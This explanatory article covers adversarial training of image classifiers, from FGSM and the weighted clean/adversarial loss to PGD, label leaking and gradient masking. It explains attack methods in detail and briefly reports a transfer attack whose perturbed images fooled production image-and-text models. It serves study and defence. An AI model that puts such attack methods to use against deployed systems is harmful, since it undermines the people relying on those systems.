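# Adversarial training on mixed clean and adversarial examples: the weighted loss, how it works, and how it fares against adaptive attacks

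## Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack procedure makes small changes to some inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the changed inputs with their correct labels. In the mixed form, the model also learns from the original inputs, and a weight in the training objective sets how much the changed ones count. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, although stronger attacks have broken most proposed defences. NIST also notes that adversarial training usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires a lot of extra computation.

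### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers (28 × 28), and one from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. A neural network turns these numbers into one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

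The loss measures how wrong that answer is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

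Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker who has this gradient knows how to change every pixel at once to raise the loss.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A clean example is an input as it came from the dataset. "Slightly" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the norms in common use. Two of them matter here. If η is the list of changes to the pixels, then

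L-infinity: ‖η‖∞ = the largest |ηᵢ|

L2: ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²)

Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 makes a change of size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2. Turning a single pixel from black to white makes a change of size 1 in both. The first change is smaller in L-infinity but larger in L2, so a budget means very little without a norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. These thresholds came from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by the full 8/255 makes a change of L2 size 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

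The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what they can query. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) groups these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). At one extreme of knowledge, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. At the other, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send queries and read the outputs. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box techniques succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

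An attacker can also prepare an attack with almost no use of the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target. This still works on current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that images perturbed against a group of public image-and-text models also fooled closed production models. When the experimenters showed Claude Opus 4.6 an image and its perturbed copy side by side, it described them as showing two different people.

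Defences are normally expected to withstand white-box attacks, in which the attacker is fully informed about the defence. Carlini and colleagues, borrowing from cryptography, argue that a defender cannot count on keeping the algorithm secret, and that robustness against a fully informed attacker also covers less informed ones, while the reverse does not hold. A fully informed attacker may also tailor the attack to the defence's particular weak point, which is called an adaptive attack.

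Norm budgets describe real attackers poorly, and the people who use them mostly admit it. A malware author doesn't care how many bytes change so long as the program still runs. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems a fair defence of the benchmark, though it means that passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it.

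Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, an input would count as robust only if no permitted change could make the model misclassify it, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might fool the model on some of these, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robustness. One large network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

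### The discovery, and the first mixed training

By 2004, well before deep learning became widespread, researchers had shown that spammers could evade linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

Their attack looks for the smallest change, in L2, that makes the network return a chosen wrong class while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise the size of the change times a constant c, plus the loss measured against the wrong class. They repeated this with different values of c until they found the smallest change that worked. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

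The examples also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. A network trained on the second half misclassified 43% of the adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first, with the distortion scaled up to an average of 0.1 per pixel. It misclassified 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size, barely more than its error rate on clean images.

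They then trained on adversarial examples as well. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced a random part of it with fresh ones, and mixed the pool into the original training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on clean images, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone (a standard penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. The gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. The experiment showed that mixed training could slightly improve accuracy on clean images, but it did not show how well the trained network would resist a new attack.

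The amount of computation was the bigger obstacle. Each adversarial example took a series of optimisations, and the examples have to be remade as the network changes, which ruled out large-scale experiments.

### Small changes that add up

The way around this came from a theory of why adversarial examples exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that simple arithmetic in high dimensions causes them, and that even a linear model is vulnerable.

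Take a classifier that separates two digits with a linear score, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel. A positive score means the first digit. If the attacker adds η to the image, the score moves by w·η. Under an L-infinity budget each pixel may move by ε up or down, so the strongest attack moves each one by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, which depends only on the sign of its weight. Nothing cancels, and the total shift is

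ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs.

Now put in some numbers. Let ε be 0.25, m be 0.05 and n be 784. Each pixel contributes a shift of 0.0125, which is trivial. Together they contribute 9.8. An image with a score of +5, which a logistic model reads as 99.3% certainty in the first digit, drops to −4.8, and the certainty falls below 1%. With ten inputs and the same weights the shift would have been 0.125, and nobody would have noticed. (The growth in proportion to n does assume that the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. If the L2 length of w stays fixed and its entries are of equal size, the shift grows with √n, which is slower but still grows without limit.)

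A neural network has no single w. Close to a given image, though, its loss J behaves approximately like a linear function of the pixels, and the input gradient ∇ₓJ plays the part of the weights:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

The argument from the linear case then carries over, and the change that raises this approximate loss most within the budget is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of size ε. For a two-class linear model, this gives the exact worst case. Applying it to a deep network assumes that the linear approximation holds across the whole step. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was reasonable because designers deliberately make networks behave nearly linearly so that they are easier to train.

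FGSM fools undefended models on most images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) got 89.4% of the FGSM examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% wrong. Although this ε is large, people can read the altered digits without difficulty because the originals are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, but the images had been rescaled, so this ε isn't comparable with the 8/255 of later benchmarks.

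FGSM's inventors built it to be fast, as Carlini and Wagner stress, and it doesn't find the smallest change that fools the model. Later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) do better by taking many small steps. But FGSM needs only one gradient per example, which is fast enough to compute at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way, with an objective that gave clean and adversarial examples equal weight.

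Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy broad connected regions, where the wrong answer persists as the input moves further in the right direction. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that they sit in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a classifier that averaged twelve networks, and it still got 91.1% of the adversarial examples wrong, so the quirks of individual networks can't be the main cause. If different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, that would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear account doesn't explain every case.

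More than a decade later, there is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, describes their origin as an open area of research. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them mainly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the interference adds up on the one feature that matters. In small artificial networks, where Gorton and Lewis could control the overlap, networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable. They could not control it in real networks, so the causal claim is weaker there. The superposition explanation, like the linear one, relies on many small effects adding up, so the arithmetic behind FGSM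 seems to hold even if the linear theory turns out to be incomplete.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Computing gradients to produce small changes can look like needless trouble. Why not add random noise within the same budget and train on that?

If all the weights in the earlier 784-pixel linear classifier are the same size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero and the typical shift is about 0.35, compared with 9.8 for the attacker. A score of +5 hardly moves, and half the time it moves further toward the correct class, so the noisy image is no harder to classify than the original.

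The ratio of 9.8 to 0.35 is 28, the square root of 784, and this square-root relationship holds beyond this example. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a classifier with n inputs, noise in a random direction has to be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it flips the label. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes doesn't curve too sharply. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the effect on MNIST. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

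Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise as a training method. They trained one maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε. On FGSM examples, the first had an error rate of 86.2% and the second 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the undefended network. Noise training therefore gave essentially no protection, and both networks remained more than 97% confident in their mistakes. In the experiments of *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), adding noise during training on high-dimensional data reduced accuracy, and this loss appeared to outweigh any marginal gain in robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to a search through all the noisy copies of the images for the few that are hard for the model, and the gradient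 makes this search practical.

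## The weighted loss and the training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the FGSM examples directly into the training loss:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

θ stands for all the network's weights, x for a clean image and y for its correct label. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the loss on its FGSM copy, with the same label, so a mistake on either version raises the total. The constant α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. It was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values.

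The FGSM copy depends on θ as well as on x, so training generates a new copy each time it uses the image.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this training cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. FGSM examples computed on an undefended network fooled the trained network 19.6% of the time, while examples computed on the trained network fooled the undefended one 40.9% of the time. All of these figures come from the one-step attack that the network trained on, so they overstate its robustness.

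The error rate on clean images fell too, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly, with a clean error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs, about equal to the best result then published for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged. They also needed a different stopping rule. Training normally stops once the error on a set of held-out images no longer falls, but the clean error on those images had levelled off while the adversarial error had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop.

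### The loop, step by step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method from MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their loss covers a batch of m images, of which k are adversarial:

Loss = [ (sum of the m − k clean losses) + λ · (sum of the k adversarial losses) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

The constant λ sets how much one adversarial example counts relative to one clean example. Dividing by the total weight makes the result a weighted average, so a change in λ or k doesn't inflate the loss as a whole. They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, and trained a network called Inception v3 as follows:

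1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. Read a batch of 32 labelled images from the training set.
3. For 16 of them, draw a value of ε and compute an adversarial copy, using the network's current weights.
4. Put the 16 copies in place of their originals, next to the 16 images left alone.
5. Compute the weighted loss on these 32 images and use its gradient to update the network's weights once.
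6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network has converged.

Step 3 uses a variant of FGSM that takes one step of size ε toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, whereas FGSM raises the loss on the correct class. Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step attacks and found that this one and a version that targets a random class gave the best combination of clean and adversarial accuracy.

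The training loop draws the perturbation budget ε separately for each image because networks trained with a single fixed ε became robust only to that value. Each ε is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Small budgets are therefore more common than large ones.

Step 4 uses each image in only one form, clean or attacked, and the batch stays at 32. In Goodfellow's version, every image appears in both forms. Kurakin and colleagues found it important that each batch contain both clean and attacked images, because Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread over the current batch.

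They trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 steps, mainly so that many experiments could share one partly trained network. Introducing adversarial examples later than that hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%. A full run took about 150,000 steps on 50 machines, each with its own batch of 32.

The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly, with the same one-step attack in training and testing.

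| Network and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, clean images only | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3, mixed | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper version, clean images only | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper version, mixed | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Mixed training raised accuracy under attack from between 27% and 31% to about 74%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The deeper network lost 0.6 points. These are large gains against a weak attack, and the protection failed when Kurakin and colleagues switched to an attack with many steps. The attack's weakness may also be reflected in the table, where a budget of 16 did hardly more damage to the undefended network than a budget of 2.

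Clean accuracy improved on MNIST and fell on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. That helps on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main problem. ImageNet models still make many errors on their training images, so limiting the fit can hurt accuracy more than it helps.

### One scale for the weight

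Goodfellow's α and Kurakin's λ can't be compared directly. A common scale is the adversarial share w, the fraction of the total loss weight that falls on adversarial examples. (This w has nothing to do with the pixel weights of the linear classifier, which earlier had the same letter.) It runs from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for training on adversarial examples only. The conversions are

Goodfellow and colleagues: w = 1 − α

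Kurakin and colleagues: w = λk / ((m − k) + λk)

Goodfellow's setting gives w = 50%. In Kurakin's, half the images in the batch are adversarial, but they contribute only 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 units of weight out of 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so w = 23%.

Suppose that in one such batch the clean images have an average loss of 0.8 and the adversarial ones an average loss of 2.4. The clean losses add up to 12.8. The adversarial losses add up to 38.4, which λ reduces to 11.52. The batch loss is (12.8 + 11.52) / 20.8 = 1.17. The adversarial images contribute 47% of this loss with only 23% of the weight, because attacked images are harder.

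The adversarial images' influence on the update is a separate quantity, because an update follows the slope of the loss. For a single image, the slope with respect to the correct class's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. If every image had the average loss of its group, p would be 0.45 for the clean images and 0.09 for the adversarial ones. The adversarial images would then contribute about 33% of the total slope with respect to the correct-class scores.

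A different mix of clean and adversarial images can give the same w. With four adversarial images in a batch of 32 and λ = 2.1, w is also 23%. This mix needs a quarter of the attack computation, but each update relies on only four adversarial examples.

The symbols invite mistakes. In Goodfellow's loss a larger α means more weight on clean images, while in Kurakin's a larger λ means more weight on adversarial ones. Some recent work turns λ around. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, minimise the average adversarial loss plus λ times the average clean loss, which gives

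w = 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.3 this would be 77%, compared with 23% in Kurakin's setting. Ye and colleagues average the two groups separately, so the formula doesn't include the number of attacked images. They don't report their λ, so we can't calculate w from the paper.

Ye and colleagues' method attacks only a quarter of each batch, favoring images whose classification is uncertain, and computes the clean loss on the whole batch. On CIFAR-10 it reached 79.3% clean accuracy and 40.3% under a multi-step attack. Attacking every image gave 78.7% and 38.0%, and attacking a random quarter gave 71.3% and 30.2%. Training time fell 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, well short of the "nearly 2×" speedup they describe.

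Goodfellow's equal split is also still used. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally. The main change since 2014 is the attack, which takes 20 steps per image in Durgule's training.

### What "iterative" refers to

The word "iterative" is similarly confusing. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019) uses "iterative adversarial training" for training that makes new adversarial examples at every training iteration, which all the methods above do. In Kurakin's paper, an iterative attack takes many gradient steps to produce a single example. Kurakin's main experiments are iterative only in the first sense, because they make new examples at every training step but take only one attack step for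 each.

If every gradient pass takes the same amount of computation, a one-step attack on half the batch adds about 50% to the training computation, while a 20-step attack on every image multiplies it by about 21. Li and colleagues put the typical overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, used the name "Iterative Adversarial Training" for a different method, in which ε grows during training. They found that training on MNIST stalls if it starts with an ε above about 0.35. Starting from 0 and adding 0.01 after each pass through the data, they reached ε = 0.4. The resulting network classified 91% of test digits correctly at that budget, compared with 15% for a network trained in the usual way at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, every schedule they tried led to either poor robust accuracy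 or overfitting.

### Training on the worst case only

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the goal and derived the training method from it. If S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, they look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that loss is low. FGSM is then a one-step attempt at the inner maximum, and attacks with more steps are better attempts.

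On the common scale this is w = 1, since the formula has no separate clean term. The worst-case loss is still never lower than the clean loss, because leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) is always one of the attacker's options. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore also lowers the upper bound on the clean loss.

The formula appeals to Mądry and colleagues because a low value guarantees robustness. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed. A mixed loss has to be lower to give the same guarantee. Since the clean loss can't be negative, the worst-case loss is at most the mixed loss divided by w, so at w = 23% the mixed loss on an image has to fall below 0.16. Both guarantees require the true maximum loss, so a low loss on FGSM copies guarantees nothing about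 other perturbations.

### A case with an exact solution

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has a simple formula. Take the linear classifier that separates two digits, with pixel weights v and a constant b, and let y be +1 for the first digit and −1 for the second. The quantity y(v·x + b), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss is

ζ(−y(v·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

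Since ζ always increases with z, the attacker should make the margin as small as possible. As in the earlier linear example, the best perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, δ = −yε · sign(v). It lowers the margin by ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The worst-case loss is then

ζ(ε‖v‖₁ − y(v·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this case, but their printed formula multiplies the whole bracket by y, which is right only when y = +1. Their logistic model shows why the extra term is needed. After ordinary training on 3s and 7s from MNIST, it had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25.

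The term looks like an L1 penalty, a standard way to keep weights small by adding a multiple of ‖v‖₁ to the loss, but here it is inside ζ, so its effect depends on the margin. If ε‖v‖₁ is 9.8, as in the earlier 784-pixel example, a margin of 5 gives a worst-case loss of 4.8, and a small increase in the term raises the loss by 99% of that increase. With a margin of 15, the loss rises by only about 0.6% of the increase, so the term has almost no effect. An L1 penalty outside ζ puts the same pressure on the weights however large the margin becomes. But if the model can't fit the data, the margins stay small, the term stays active, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

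With more than two classes, an L1 penalty further overestimates the damage a perturbation can do, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could shift it independently, while a single perturbation rarely aligns with the weights of every class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in their maxout networks, where adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

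### Why the update can treat the attacked image as fixed

The attack uses the network's weights, so the attacked image depends on them. The full derivative of the adversarial loss therefore has two parts: the weights' effect on the loss with the attacked image held fixed, and their effect through changes to the attacked image. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, write out the second part for Goodfellow's objective and point out that the training ignores it. The usual training loop also ignores it, because it treats the adversarial copy like any other image from the dataset.

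In the logistic case the shortcut is exact. Differentiating the worst-case loss with respect to v gives

σ(ε‖v‖₁ − y(v·x + b)) · (ε · sign(v) − yx)

where σ is the logistic function, the slope of ζ. If we instead fix the attacked image at x′ = x − yε · sign(v) and differentiate the ordinary loss there, we get the same σ times −yx′, which is the same expression. (This assumes that no pixel weight is exactly zero.)

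It is also exact almost everywhere for FGSM on a deep network. The sign function is flat except at zero, so a tiny change in the weights leaves the FGSM perturbation unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this a drawback because training can't anticipate how the attacker will react to the new weights. They tried attacks that vary smoothly with the weights, so that training could account for this reaction, but these regularised the network much less.

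For attacks that find the true maximum, the justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image with perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in S. If S is closed and bounded, and the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, then the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in a direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), over all perturbations δ* that reach the maximum

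When only one δ* reaches the maximum, this reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), which is the gradient with the attacked image held fixed. Under an L-infinity budget, each pixel of the best perturbation usually either sits at the edge of its range, where a tiny change in the weights doesn't move it, or lies strictly inside, where the loss has zero slope. In both cases, the part of the derivative that comes from δ* changing with the weights is zero. The theorem shows that this holds whenever the maximum is unique, although Ororbia and colleagues expected that part to be nonzero whenever the budget limits the attack. The same result applies to a mixed loss, because the clean term has no attacked image and w only scales the adversarial gradient.

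Training real networks breaks the theorem's assumptions. Common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss, so its gradient isn't continuous. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training will practically never land exactly on a kink. Attacks also find local maxima of the loss and may miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the highest point within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

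Ties between maximising perturbations are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any maximising perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even when several tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The original proof establishes that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then concludes that the opposite step lowers it, but when two maxima tie, both steps can raise it.

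Cevher gives an example in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has a single weight θ, and the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the update makes θ negative and increases the worst-case loss, whatever the step size.

θ = 0 was already the best possible value, but the same thing can happen when there is room to improve. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both at 0, and two perturbations of the same image give losses of 1 − 2a + b and 1 + a + b. Both losses start at 1. If the attack returns the first perturbation, a gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights to a = 0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering b alone would have reduced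 both losses.

Exact ties in loss between different perturbations should be rare, but near-ties seem common. Cevher reports that attacks started from different points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input can leave it more sensitive to others.

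Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for several maximising perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable than the ordinary update. But the ordinary update did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain. The case for treating the attacked image as fixed is therefore mostly empirical, and rests on Mądry and colleagues' finding that the adversarial loss fell steadily when they trained this way. It also depends on the attack, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can misdirect training when the attack falls well short of the true maximum.

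## How the adversarial examples are made during training

The inner attack, which makes the adversarial examples during training, determines how close those examples come to the worst case. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, so its single full-size step can fail to raise the loss much if the gradient changes along the way. The alternative is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

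### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, one of the attacks that Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet, starts from the clean image (δ = 0) and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size. The clip operation, or projection, cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε, so the image never leaves the perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and took 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16.

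Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same moves from a random starting point. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.) In the version that Mądry and colleagues used for training, the attack goes as follows:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at this perturbed image, holding the network's weights fixed.
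3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps, then train on the result.

The CIFAR-10 attack used a budget of ε = 8, a step size of α = 2 and K = 7 steps. A pixel that starts 5 above its clean value and keeps a positive gradient moves to +7 and then to +9, which the projection cuts to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel moves back to +6. A pixel that starts at −8 can reach at most +6 in seven steps, so even this attack can't reach every allowed perturbation from every starting point.

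Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass through the network, so K steps on every image multiply the training computation by roughly K + 1. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and 7-step PGD training took 5,418, about seven times as long.

### What one-step training leaves open

Kurakin's mixed training used adversarial examples made with one attack step, and it gave the network little protection against multi-step attacks. At ε = 16, the trained Inception v3 network classified about 74% of one-step examples correctly. When the attack took many steps toward the least likely class, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network scored 23.2% and the undefended one 25.9%, and the trained network was also slightly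 worse at the smaller values of ε.

A separate problem appeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM. At ε = 8, the network classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones, although an attack should make images harder to classify. They attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

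The effect disappeared with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. A network trained and tested on steps toward the least likely class scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial ones at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues also found leaking in Goodfellow's earlier MNIST network, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because ordinary errors on adversarial examples were far more common.

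### Training that weakens the attack

Label leaking inflates the score on one kind of attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) identified a more general failure. One-step training minimises the loss on the examples that the one-step attack finds. A flexible network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no permitted change produces a high loss. It can also bend the loss surface close to each training image, so that the gradient there points the wrong way and the attack returns a harmless perturbation. Both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well. Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that the designer didn't intend.

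The second solution is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradients are a poor guide for attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Tramèr and colleagues found it in Kurakin's own network. On an undefended Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, meaning their directions had become less alike. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10), so the loss hadn't simply gone flat around the images.

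Transfer attacks confirmed that the trained network's own gradients were misleading. One-step examples computed on the network itself fooled it 26.6% of the time, while examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 fooled it 36.3% of the time, so an attacker with full access to the network did worse than one without it. Examples from the trained network were also weaker against other networks, fooling the undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples from an undefended Inception v3.

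### A case in one dimension

Take an image with a single pixel, which the attacker may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss rises above its clean value by

ℓ(δ) = 0.1δ + δ²(1 − δ)/2

The slope of the loss is ℓ′(δ) = 0.1 + δ − 1.5δ², which equals +0.1 at the clean image, so FGSM steps right to δ = 1, where ℓ = 0.10. The basic iterative method also moves right from the clean image, but its small steps lead it to a local maximum at δ = 0.755, where ℓ = 0.145. The true maximum is at the other end of the allowed range, at δ = −1, where ℓ = 0.9. If training used either attack, this image would appear nearly safe, and taking more steps from the same start would not correct the mistake.

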